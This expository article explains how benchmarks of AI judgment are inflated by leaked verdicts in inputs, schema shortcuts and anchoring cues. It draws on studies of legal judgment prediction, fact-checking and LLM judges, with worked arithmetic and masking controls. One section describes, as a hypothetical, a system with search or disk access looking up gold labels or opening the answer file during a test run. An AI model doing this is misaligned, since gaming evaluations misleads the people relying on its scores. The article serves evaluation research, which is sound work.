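# Leakage and shortcuts in evaluating AI judgment: stated verdicts, gold-label lookup and schema shortcuts

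## What a benchmark score is meant to show about judgment

An AI system makes a judgment when it decides, for example, which party wins a dispute, whether a claim is true, or which of two answers is better. Researchers measure how well systems do this mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases whose correct decisions someone has settled beforehand. A system can match those decisions without judging the cases. It may find the decision stated in the material it receives, gain access to the answer file, or earn points from the required reply format. These shortcuts raise the score but would not help with a new case that comes without its answer.

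### The parts of a judgment benchmark

A hypothetical benchmark contains 200 tenancy disputes, typically ones in which a landlord has kept the deposit and the tenant wants it back. The input is the text the system receives about a case, such as the lease, the letters and a description of a stained carpet. The system replies with a verdict, which is its final decision for one side or the other, not the reasons it gives. Each case has a gold label, the answer that counts as correct, which in this example the benchmark's makers copied from the tribunal's ruling. The harness is the software that runs the test. It presents the cases, gives the system any tools it may use, extracts the verdict from the reply and checks it against the gold label. The score is the share of cases in which the verdict matches the gold label.

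Machine learning has tested systems in roughly this way since the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, turned from grand promises to narrow problems with public training data and unseen test data. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recount that history and write the error rate as an average over the test cases:

R̂(f) = (1/|D|) · Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

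Here f is the system, D the set of test cases, x an input, y its gold label and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch. For a simple verdict, the penalty is 1 if wrong and 0 if right, so accuracy is one minus the formula's value. The formula uses only the input, the reply and the label, not how the system got from the input to the reply. Two systems that give the same verdicts therefore get the same score, even if one weighs the lease and the other copies the ruling.

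### Four premises between score and ability

A tenants' charity looking at how a system decided 200 old disputes mainly wants to infer how it would decide the next one. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with intelligence tests. They call it construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability that its users take it to measure. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as general capabilities.

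Freiesleben and Zezulka put the inference as M(F) ∧ A → I. The measured scores M of a set of systems F, together with assumptions A, support a conclusion I. They borrow a picture from educational testing, in which the assumptions are the spans of a bridge, and one failing span can bring the conclusion down while the others stand. The bolder the conclusion, the more spans it needs. For a benchmark of judgment the assumptions come down to four:

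- Correct labels: the gold labels are right.
- Permitted information: the system had only the information that the test allowed.
- Dependence on the case: the scored answer depended on what the case contains.
- Representative items: the cases in the test represent the task that people care about.

Each of these requirements matters in practice. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of the photographs in ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for image recognition, have several plausible labels, although the benchmark assigns only one. If a set of tenancy cases included many about deposits and none about evictions, a score on it would support a claim about deposit cases, not about tenancy cases in general. The requirement that the system use only permitted information includes Freiesleben and Zezulka's condition that the test data be independent of the system, which training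 on the test cases would violate. The clearest statement of the requirement that answers depend on the case is in 2018 work on language inference, described below.

### Three routes around the case

Direct verdict use means adopting a verdict that the input states or another component supplies, instead of deriving one. If the tenancy files come from a tribunal's website and some inputs still include the closing paragraph with the ruling, the premise of permitted information fails. Some stated verdicts are legitimate inputs, such as an earlier decision now under appeal or a recommendation from another model in the same pipeline. In these cases the premise of permitted information holds, but dependence on the case may not.

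Gold-label lookup means that a system obtains the gold label during a run from a file, a web page, a tool or the harness. A system with a search tool might find the tribunal's published ruling, or one with access to the disk might open the answer file. The system then uses information it isn't permitted to use, even if none of the inputs it was given reveals the label.

The schema is the prescribed form of an answer: its options, fields, permitted values and parsing rules. A system uses a schema shortcut when it scores through features of the schema instead of the content of the case. For example, if the harness records every unreadable reply as "landlord", a system that returns gibberish gets credit for each case that the landlord won. The system has received no forbidden information, but its answers don't depend on the case.

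A system that relies on any of these routes fails the requirement that its verdict depend on the case. If someone rewrites the facts so that the other party ought to win, but leaves the stated ruling, answer file or parsing rule unchanged, the verdict will stay the same. But a system can have access to a route without relying on it. With the ruling in its input, it may still reach its verdict from the lease. It then fails the requirement that its input contain only permitted information, but its verdict still depends on the case. The score does not distinguish systems that rely on a route from those that only have access to it.

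Three terms that writers often mix up therefore need separate definitions. Leakage is information about the gold label reaching the system by a route that the test's makers intended to exclude. A shortcut is a way of reaching the scored answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. Leakage can occur without a shortcut, as with the unused ruling, and a shortcut can occur without leakage, as with the gibberish replies. Contamination counts as leakage when the training data includes the answers. *DCR* (2025), a method for measuring contamination, makes this distinction by assigning separate levels to models exposed to the test items alone and models exposed to the items with their labels.

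The literature uses "leakage" and "contamination" more loosely. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) calls training overlap "data leakage". *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) uses "contamination" for answers a model acquires during the test as well as those it absorbed in training. It sensibly adds that prior access is harmless in itself and becomes contamination only when it lets the system reach the score by some means other than the claimed capability. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that models sometimes got leaked questions wrong, so it offers two definitions of leakage. The weak definition counts every item flagged as leaked, and the strong one counts only flagged items that the model also answers correctly.

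### What a leak does to the number

Suppose 60 of the 200 tenancy inputs contain the ruling. A system gets all 60 of those right, and 110 of the other 140. It scores 170 out of 200, or 85%, overall, but 78.6% on the 140 inputs that don't contain the ruling.

Write λ for the share of leaked cases, a(leaked) for the accuracy on them and a(clean) for the accuracy on the rest. The overall accuracy A is then the weighted average:

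A = λ·a(leaked) + (1 − λ)·a(clean)

0.85 = 0.30 × 1.00 + 0.70 × 0.786

Subtracting a(clean) from both sides gives A − a(clean) = λ·(a(leaked) − a(clean)). The headline score exceeds the clean score by the share of leaked cases times the gap between the two groups, here 0.30 × 21.4, or 6.4 points. With the same gap and only 6 leaked cases, the excess would be about 0.6 points, which is hardly noticeable. A leak also shrinks the differences between systems' scores. If a weaker system scored 60% on the clean cases and also copied every stated ruling, it would score 72% overall, so a real difference of almost 19 points would appear on the leaderboard as 13.

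The 21.4-point gap does not prove that the system copied the rulings. The gap is nearly four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation, but a difference in difficulty is a better one. Perhaps rulings tend to survive in the files of short disputes with a single issue, which are easy. If the system would have got 58 of the 60 cases right with the ruling deleted, its score without the leak would be 84%, and the leak added one point. If the 60 cases are as hard as the clean ones, it would have got about 47 right, and its score would be near 78.5%. If they are harder and it would have got 36 right, its score would be 73%, and the leak added 12 points. The results are consistent with all three possibilities. Distinguishing between them requires a masked control, in which the same 60 cases are run again with the ruling removed.

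In image recognition, a gap between scores on an old and a new test seems to have come from differences between the tests rather than from years of tuning models to the old one. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test with new photographs, following the original collection method. Established models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, though their ranking hardly changed. The gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models, whereas accumulated tuning should have made it larger. Recht's team attributed the gap to subtle differences in how the two sets were assembled.

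### Hypothesis-only baselines and shortcut learning

The modern form of the worry arose in 2018 from work on a task called natural language inference. A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies them by whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build SNLI, the large Stanford dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers photo captions and had them write one hypothesis of each kind for each caption.

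Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It never saw the premises, so it could not judge how the hypotheses related to them. It still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, it labelled between 52% and 54% correctly. It could do this because the people who wrote the hypotheses worked quickly and fell into habits, such as using negation for contradictions and adding a purpose for neutral sentences. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote that she was *not* taking money as the contradiction, and that she was providing for her family as the neutral sentence.

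At the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their model did significantly better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, reaching 69.0% on SNLI. It gained nothing on the other four, so the flaw was in particular datasets and not in the task. All 52 hypotheses they counted with the word "Nobody" were contradictions. They also stated a necessary condition for interesting inference, that it should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. If "premise" is replaced with "case", this condition becomes dependence on the case.

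Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test by whether their classifier had got an item right (Easy) or wrong (Hard) and retrained three leading models. The best of them scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on Easy items and 72.7% on Hard ones. The tenancy formula applies here too. With 67% of the items Easy, the weighted average matches the overall score to within rounding. The caution about difficulty also applies. Some Easy items involve real inference, such as from "dog" to "animal", and correct answers to them should count. Hard items can still contain giveaways, because deleting the contradictions that contain "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. Poliak and colleagues found a related complication on a dataset where their model scored 86.6%, against a best published result of 80.6%. Part of its success seems to have come from ordinary knowledge about words, such as that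 experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Such knowledge is not an artifact of the dataset, but using it is still not inference from a premise.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models, like those written by crowd workers, contain clues to their labels.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped such findings from across the field as examples of shortcut learning. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons using pictures where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns the positions rather than the shapes, so it does very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once the shapes move. In a real case, a classifier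 detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and used this together with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

They define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. This is a little narrower than the definition above, which requires only that the rule bypass the ability. They point out that test cases drawn from the same source as the training cases cannot separate a shortcut from the intended solution, because both give the right answers there. They remark that a lookup table would do just as well if the only goal were to reproduce the labels. They adapt a rule of thumb from animal psychology, that one should not credit a system with a high-level ability when a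 shortcut adequately explains the result. The rule limits only what can be concluded from the evidence, and they add that neural networks may well acquire such abilities.

### Predicting moral verdicts and reasoning morally

The routes so far undermine the premises about permitted information and dependence on the case. A critique of moral benchmarks challenges the other two premises, and it would apply even if no system cheated. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. About half asked the models for justifications, and 27 graded the quality of the reasoning, but none checked whether the verdict was actually based on the justification.

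Their objection to the gold labels is philosophical. Reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, so a majority vote does not establish the right answer, and different ways of combining the annotators' opinions give different answers. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts stay within reasonable bounds, and whether it can justify them, treats similar cases alike and makes reasonable mistakes. The objection applies less to labels from a tenancy tribunal, whose rulings have legal authority, than to labels from online votes about who behaved badly.

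*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) argues that predicting what people will judge is a different task from reasoning well about what is right. By analogy, a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and its accuracy would not make it competent at mathematics. The analogy is strongest when the gold labels record popular opinion. When the labels are better justified than that, matching them on unfamiliar cases is some evidence of competence, though it doesn't show how the system reached its answers.

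Kilov and colleagues also tested the premise about representative items. Published moral vignettes usually arrive with the relevant facts already picked out, so the model doesn't have to find them. In a first experiment, 590 people compared answers by six language models and by lay people to 12 published vignettes, and no model did significantly worse than the lay answers on any of five measures. A second experiment used 12 new vignettes, with loaded language removed and the relevant facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse at identifying what mattered morally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of beating the lay answer on that measure fell from about 53% to about 41% in their statistical model.

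The vignette sets were small, and the models tested have since been superseded. The lay answers also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of several for each vignette but took each model's first answer. The larger problem is that the new vignettes both contained more clutter than the old ones and could not have been in any model's training data. Either difference could have lowered the results. Separating the two effects would require adding the same clutter to the published vignettes or removing it from the new ones.

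## Direct verdict use: the answer is stated in the input

Benchmarks of judgment are easiest to build from cases that have already been decided, but documents about those cases usually include the decision. A court publishes its ruling together with its reasons, and a fact-checker who rates a claim false presents the evidence in the same article. A system given such a document can simply copy the verdict. An LLM judge, a language model that grades other systems' answers, can likewise copy a label attached to an answer. With documents, though, the problem arises earlier, when the benchmark's makers choose the input.

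### Printed rulings and hindsight wording

Leakage is explicit when the document states the outcome, for example that a claim "succeeds" or that the tribunal struck it out. It is implicit when the writer, who already knew the outcome, chose words that hint at it. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of evidence that was "not accepted" and a party who "failed to establish" an allegation, phrases a judge would be unlikely to use after finding for that party.

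Deleting the ruling removes only explicit leakage. A typical Swiss court decision has an introduction, the facts, the legal considerations and the ruling. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021), a multilingual benchmark, gives models only the facts, because that section is closest to a description of the case that someone might have before the decision. Court clerks told the benchmark's makers that writing the considerations takes about 85% of drafting time (50% in criminal cases), so a prediction that needed them would come too late to save much work.

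But the judge's decision also shapes the facts section. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out that judges determine the legal facts from the evidence the parties present, and usually finalise them only when they reach judgment. In a dispute over a tenancy deposit, the parties may disagree mainly about whether the carpet was already stained when the tenant moved in. If the facts section records that it was, that section contains most of the judge's decision, even with the ruling removed.

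*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) argues that studies using final judgments as input provide no real-world evidence that AI is useful for predicting judgments, because final judgments include the verdict. This is a fair point about forecasting, since a forecast is useful only before the judgment is available. An experiment would be needed to measure how much of the reported accuracy came from the leaked verdicts.

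### What a keyword scan finds

The easiest check is a keyword scan, a no-model baseline that searches each input for the names of the possible answers and returns one that it finds. If the scan scores clearly higher than always giving the most common label, the inputs contain answers that a system could copy.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, applied such a scan to decisions from the public court registries of France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The benchmark takes its gold labels from the structured information that the registries attach to each decision, such as the type of court. Most of the tasks therefore concern the document rather than the dispute, such as identifying which type of court issued it or whether it is a judgment or an order. Only one task, on French decisions, asks for the outcome of the case, and for that task the models see the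 facts section without the ruling. Although the benchmark mostly doesn't test the ability to decide cases, answers leak from a document in the same way whatever the label is, and the leak is easy to measure here.

The scan searches the first 1,500 characters of the text that the models see for the names of the offered labels. It returns the longest name it finds, or the most common label if it finds none. In the Dutch judgment-form task, half the documents are court decisions (*uitspraak*) and half are advisory opinions by the Procurator General at the supreme court (*conclusie*), so always giving the same answer scores 50%. The scan scores 96%, helped by the metadata line "Conclusie" above each opinion. In the French court-type task, it scores 84%, while always answering with the most common label scores 33%. Decisions of the Cour de cassation, France's highest ordinary court, open with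 the court's name.

Most of this leakage comes from the documents themselves, and a clerk would be right to read the court's name from the heading. In Lithuania, however, some of it came from how the texts were collected. Each one included a header from the court portal that stated the type of case and its subject categories. When Ovcharov removed the header, the number of leaking documents fell from all 1,000 to 58, and the scan's score on the type of case fell from 75% to 49%. Always guessing the most common label would score 25%. A header like this is easy to overlook because it seems incidental to the text, but removing it is simple once a scan has found it.

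A low scan score is weaker evidence than a high one. In six tasks, the scan did no better than always guessing the most common label. On one of these, identifying the type of Dutch proceedings, the models still scored between 82% and 97%, which Ovcharov takes to mean that a task can be free of leaked names and still be easy. But all six prompts require an answer in English, so a model that reads a Dutch decision has to reply "appeal" or "cassation". If the scan looked for those English words, it could have missed a Dutch heading with the same meaning.

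### What masking the answer does to the models

A scan can show that the answer is in the input, but not whether a model uses it. To test for use, Ovcharov ran a masked control on the six tasks where the scan had beaten always guessing the most common label. The control replaced every label name and its inflected forms, such as *wyrok*, *wyroku* and *wyrokiem* for the Polish word for judgment, with a neutral placeholder. This removed 6 to 10 words per document on average. When Ovcharov reran the scan, it did no better than guessing the most common label in any of the six tasks, so the mask had removed what the scan was finding. The same nine models then answered from the masked text. The table gives the results, with changes in accuracy in percentage points.

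| Task | Most common label | Scan, original text | Scan, masked text | Median change, nine models | Largest loss | Models with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch judgment form | 50% | 96.5% | 51.2% | −15.6 | −47.5 | 6 |
| Czech judgment form | 50% | 56.3% | 45.8% | −15.5 | −26.0 | 8 |
| Lithuanian case type | 25% | 48.8% | 25.1% | −14.8 | −27.2 | 8 |
| French judgment form | 21% | 45.0% | 16.9% | −13.9 | −30.1 | 7 |
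| Polish judgment form | 33% | 66.5% | 33.2% | −8.3 | −11.6 | 6 |
| French court type | 33% | 83.9% | 33.2% | −1.1 | −6.7 | 4 |

The last column rests on McNemar's test, which ignores the documents that a model gets right both times or wrong both times. Suppose b documents change from right to wrong under the mask and c change from wrong to right. If the mask makes no real difference, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

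p = 2 · Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

On the Dutch task, Llama 4 Maverick got all 998 documents right with the names in place and 993 without them. If each of the five changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all five would go the same way with probability 2/32, or about 0.06, so the drop could be due to chance.

Nine models and six tasks make 54 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, two or three would be significant by chance even if masking had no effect. Holm's correction guards against this by sorting the p-values and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/54, the next below 0.05/53, and so on until one fails. Qwen3 235B's 0.8-point loss on French court type, with a p-value of 0.02, would be significant on its own but is not after the correction. The loss remains significant in 39 of the 54 pairs of model and task.

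The largest loss was on the Dutch task, where Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%. Without the names, it could hardly tell an advisory opinion from a court decision. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at 99.9%. The nine models scored within 0.6 points of one another on the original text, but their scores spanned 47.6 points on the masked text. The leak had hidden a difference between models, as in the tenancy example, and on other tasks it also changed which model came first. On the original text, only two of the benchmark's tasks had a model that significantly beat all the others: Qwen3 235B on French judgment form and Mistral Large 3 on Lithuanian case type. With the names masked, Sonnet 5 led both, by 8.8 and 7.1 points.

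The result for French court type was quite different. Masking the names lowered the scan's score from 84% to 33%, so the names alone had been enough to answer most items. Yet the median model lost only 1.1 points. The models could evidently recognise the court by other means, perhaps by procedural terms such as *pourvoi*, an appeal to the Cour de cassation. A model does not always depend on an answer that is available in the input, and the scan cannot show which models do. Ovcharov overlooked this in an earlier version of the paper, which inferred that models were looking words up on Polish judgment form because they barely beat the scan. Masking lowered the scan's score from 66% to 33%, but the models still scored between 57% and 71%.

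The control tests whether a model needs the names, but it can't show whether the model uses them when they are present. A model might copy the heading when it can and rely on other clues when it can't, and score almost the same with or without the names. Detecting this would require planting a false name in the text and checking whether the model's verdict changes to match it.

A loss under masking can also have causes other than the missing answer. The harness read only the first line of each reply, and Claude Haiku 4.5 more often wrote a paragraph once the names were gone. On Lithuanian case type it did so 226 times, up from 89, so part of its 18.7-point loss there is a matter of format. (An earlier release of the benchmark had a worse scoring fault. It marked answers with Czech accents as wrong, which lowered some models' accuracy by up to 90 points.)

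A high score on masked text does not prove legal understanding either. In the Dutch documents, the masking did not remove the name of the Procurator General's office, which issues every advisory opinion, and the models that stayed accurate used that name to answer. Ovcharov therefore treats accuracy on masked text as an upper bound on what a task measures beyond looking up names.

Masking more of the text would remove more clues to the answer, but also more of the facts of the case. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses two datasets in which a model must predict which statutes apply to a case. Some of the case descriptions gave the section numbers, so every number in the text was replaced with a fixed character. This also removed dates, ages and sums of money that might matter to the case.

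### Employment tribunal claims

Watson and colleagues studied whether a worker's claim succeeds at the UK Employment Tribunal. They collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 published judgments. For each claim, language models had extracted a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts that was meant to leave out the outcome. A system had to use these two texts to predict a win, a loss or something else, such as an order for more evidence. A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert with the full judgments labelled the 1,128 test claims.

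Two law doctoral students who specialised in employment law predicted the outcomes of the same test claims from the same short texts. They also marked every claim whose text revealed the outcome. Between them, they marked 289 claims, about a quarter, even though the instructions for the summaries were meant to keep outcomes out. Their guidelines counted only explicitly revealed outcomes as leakage, so the unmarked claims may well contain subtler hints.

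The study scored predictions by macro-F1, which rates a system on each of the three outcomes, counting both false alarms and misses, and averages the results. Always answering "loss" would score about 22 out of 100, based on the shares of outcomes in the whole collection. The students scored about 51. DeepSeek, a large language model, scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. The best system, at 62.27, was a simple classifier that adds up weights for three-word phrases. It was trained on tens of thousands of labelled claims and could learn how often each kind succeeds, which the students could not, so its lead over them does not show better legal reasoning.

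Nearly all the trained classifiers did better on the marked claims than on the others. The marked claims may have been easier, which could explain part of the gap, so Watson and colleagues also changed the text. They had DeepSeek pick out which of the classifier's 5,000 phrases seemed to reveal an outcome, and it chose 200 (4%). A new classifier given only these phrases scored 56.07, above the students and six points below the full-text score. The original classifier scored 60.85 on texts with the phrases removed, and a classifier trained and tested without them scored 61.62.

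The first result is a reason not to take a good score at face value, because a classifier that saw only fragments such as "claimant failed to", with the rest of the dispute deleted, beat two trained lawyers. The last result, however, is evidence against dismissing the whole field. Removing those phrases and retraining lowered the score by only 0.65 points, so the phrases were sufficient for most of the original score but not necessary for it. Without retraining, the score fell by 1.4 points, which is about the standard error of a single score on 1,128 claims and therefore weak evidence that the original classifier relied on the phrases.

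Both conclusions depend on the list of phrases, which is doubtful. A law professor and a doctoral student independently classified 30 of the phrases and agreed on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the student on 67% and with the professor on 53%, where chance agreement would be about 50%. One of the listed phrases with a large weight towards a win is "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a common kind of claim about wages. If such claims often succeed, a lawyer would also use that fact to predict the outcome, so the phrase would not be leakage.

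The list probably also misses a good deal. The summaries all derive from finished judgments, and a judge who has decided that a dismissal was unfair will select and order the facts to fit that decision, which deleting 200 phrases cannot undo. Watson and colleagues describe what the retrained classifier found as genuine legal signal, but some of its score of 61.62 may come from less obvious wording that still reflects the verdict.

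Documents written before the decision avoid this problem. Watson and colleagues cite a study of the European Court of Human Rights by Medvedeva and colleagues, in which performance fell when models learned from such documents instead of summaries of the judgments. They note that early documents may also lack information the court later relied on, so removing leaks may not explain the whole fall. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) used only filings made before the outcome, from ordinary civil cases in state and federal courts. Its forecasts of three possible outcomes, including settlement, were right for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always predicting the most common outcome. The most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were right for 95% to 97% of documents, but the method could make them for only about 5% of documents. This is better evidence against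 blanket scepticism than the tribunal result, and it suggests that outcomes can be predicted without leaks, though only modestly well.

### Removing verdicts from fact-checking articles

In fact-checking, the article with the best evidence about a claim usually also states the verdict. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) used such articles as evidence for 190 claims in each of four languages. To prevent leakage, Shah had GPT-4o-mini delete any sentence that named a verdict label, quoted a fact-checker's conclusion or strongly implied that the claim was true or false, and leave the rest of each article unchanged.

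The rule is sensible, but Shah reports no check of the deletions and no run on the uncut articles, so its effect is unknown. The scores don't show it either, because Shah counted only the answer "Refuted" as correct. That is the label of 181 of the 190 English claims, but of only 109 of the 190 German ones. Llama 3.1 8B's German score of 70.53% corresponds to 134 claims, more than carry the label. The score therefore seems to be the share of claims that the model called refuted, rightly or wrongly, and a system that always gave this answer would then get 100%. A debunking tone left in the articles could push a model toward that answer without any weighing of evidence.

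Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, did compare cut and uncut articles. They took 2,982 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, spread evenly over five ratings from true to false, so that guessing scores about 20%. Three annotators cut the articles by hand, at 20 to 25 minutes each. They removed sentences such as "so the claim is incorrect", along with the fact-checkers' commentary. On the uncut articles, three small language models rated 45%, 51% and 60% of the claims correctly. On the cut ones they managed 34%, 28% and 28%. The average loss was 22 points, and the model with the best score on the uncut articles lost the most. (The paper's abstract gives the 22 as a drop in macro-F1, but the scores it prints for that measure imply about 26.)

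Part of the loss could come from evidence that was removed along with the verdicts. The articles became 18% shorter on average, and the annotators dropped 18 claims because the remaining text no longer settled them. For the other claims, the remaining text seems to have been enough for a human reader to reach a verdict. On a sample of 200 claims, the three annotators and PolitiFact's own rating agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That agreement may overstate how much evidence remained, since annotators who had just deleted a verdict could remember it. Shukla and colleagues also concede that they left some cues in because removing them would have removed text needed to judge the claim.

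### When strong evidence amounts to a verdict

One of the PolitiFact claims is that a photo shows a crash in Eminence, Indiana. The annotators deleted the remark that an old picture "is being mischaracterized" and a closing clause saying that the photo doesn't show what people claim. The article also reports that a photographer named Lawrence Jenkins took the picture a year earlier in Fort Worth, Texas, where 133 vehicles had crashed on icy roads. That settles the claim just as firmly as the deleted remarks do. How strongly a passage supports or refutes the claim is therefore the wrong criterion for deleting it. If an editor cut everything decisive, the right verdict based on the remaining text would be that there isn't enough evidence.

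A better way to tell evidence from a stated verdict is to keep the sentence and change the claim. If the claim were that the photo shows a crash in Fort Worth, the sentence about Jenkins would support it, and a reader could discover this only by comparing the two. The remark about mischaracterisation would still point to "false", which would now be wrong. Because a reader can get an answer from that remark without looking at the claim, it fails the condition that Poliak and colleagues set for inference, that the answer depend on both texts.

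The test suggests an easy way to check any set of stripped articles, which is to train a classifier on the articles without the claims. If the classifier predicts the ratings much better than always guessing the most common label would, the text still contains verdicts, or at least traces of them. The PolitiFact articles might fail this check because their length alone gives some information about the rating. Even after cutting, articles on false claims average about 590 tokens (words or pieces of words), and those on half-true claims average about 860.

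Whether a sentence leaks the verdict can depend on who wrote it. "The photo was not taken in Eminence" is testimony that whoever judges the claim should weigh if the town's mayor said it to a local paper, but it restates the verdict if the fact-checker wrote it as a conclusion, so no rule about wording can separate the two cases. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) searched for leaked evidence by web address and by typical phrases, and found two common kinds of false alarm. Some flagged texts dealt with a different claim about the same incident, such as another version of President Obama's promise about unemployment. Others discussed fake news or fact-checking in general.

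Filtering by source and date does not require interpreting sentences. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) excludes more than 150 fact-checking sites and limits its web searches to pages published before the claim. Excluding only the article that checked the claim would not be enough because, according to *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024), the verdict still gets in through other organisations that checked the same claim or repeated the result.

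A cut-off date can also lower accuracy by leaving a model with too little evidence. Lu and Setiawan (2026) measured its effect on two benchmarks in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, after removing evidence from fact-checking sites. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web, the language model Qwen3-14B was 6.3 points more accurate with all the remaining evidence than with only the evidence they could date to before the claim. The difference was 9.0 points for the 54% of claims where the cut-off left no evidence, and 3.1 points for the rest. They treat 3.1 points as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the filter also discards pages whose date they couldn't establish. On QuanTemp++, a set of numerical claims, the difference was close to zero, because only about 4% of the evidence was later than the claim.

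A document published after a claim may be evidence rather than a verdict. If a minister misstates the unemployment rate in March, the official figure published in April may be the best evidence available. That figure is leakage if the system is meant to check claims on the day they appear, but it is an ordinary source if the system settles old disputes, and filtering it out then makes the test worse. The sentence about Jenkins avoids this problem because its facts were on record before anyone posted the photo as a crash in Eminence. Still, a fact-checker had to find those facts. A system that reaches the right verdict from the stripped article has shown that it can read evidence someone else selected, but not that it can find the evidence itself.

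## Labels and cues that sway an AI judge

A fact-checker's article states the verdict in its own text, but an LLM judge more often gets cues from a line the pipeline adds alongside the text, such as an earlier judge's score, a reviewer's note that the answer failed, or a label naming the author. Some of these cues reveal the gold label, while others are unrelated to it but still change the judge's verdict.

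### Cues that carry the gold label and cues that don't

Suppose a judge choosing between two verdicts would be right on a share a of cases without any cue. It follows the cue on a share f of cases, and the cue is right on a share c. If f is the same for easy and hard cases, the judge's accuracy is:

A = (1 − f)·a + f·c

If a judge follows a cue in a fraction f of cases, its accuracy changes by f·(c − a), where c is the cue's accuracy and a is the judge's accuracy without it. Suppose a judge of tenancy disputes is right 75% of the time without the cue and follows the cue in 20% of cases. If the cue is always the tribunal's ruling, accuracy rises to 80%, which is leakage. Accuracy falls to 70% if the cue is right half the time, and to 60% if it is always wrong. A cue that is right 75% of the time leaves accuracy unchanged, even though it decides a fifth of the verdicts.

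Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured the effect of wrong labels on real data. A company's classifier had sorted marketing messages into three classes, and people had supplied the correct ones. GPT-4.1 then classified the messages again. On 219 messages that the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1 was correct 76.3% of the time without a label and 68.5% of the time when the prompt gave a randomly chosen wrong label as the earlier result. It switched to the wrong label on 17 (10%) of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without a label.

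The other 222 messages were ones that the classifier had got wrong, and here the prompt supplied the classifier's own mistake. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes without the label but only 11.3% with it. It had already agreed with the mistake on 65.8% of the messages, and this rose to 81.5%. That is a net 46% of the verdicts that could still have moved to the wrong label, compared with about 8% in the first group. So f is not constant. The second group was probably harder, and its wrong labels were more plausible, because a classifier had actually made those mistakes. If correct labels also have most influence on hard cases, a leak adds most to the score where the judge is weakest. (The prompts with labels also gave an attempt number, so the label may not account for the whole effect.)

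### Changing the labels on the same two texts

To separate a label's influence from the quality of the text, an experimenter can keep the text and change the label. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated*, did this with five small open-weight judges and 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of their experiments the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so neither deserved to win. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older method that extracts sentences from the document. There were five conditions:

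- Blind: no labels. This is the reference for the others.
- Truth: the correct labels. The change from Blind measures the effect of accurate information about the source.
- Flip: the same labels, swapped. A judge that follows the labels should reverse its preference, while one that relies on the texts should not.
- Placebo: a credible-looking badge that carries no information. This measures the effect of having any label at all.
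- Reveal-After: swapped labels first, then the correct ones. This tests whether the judge abandons a verdict it has already given.

("Truth" is a loose name for the paraphrase pairs, since a language model wrote both summaries.)

Their main measure of anchoring on a label is the share of all movement in the verdicts that goes toward the summary the label favours:

LAO = LDS / (LDS + OLS + TS)

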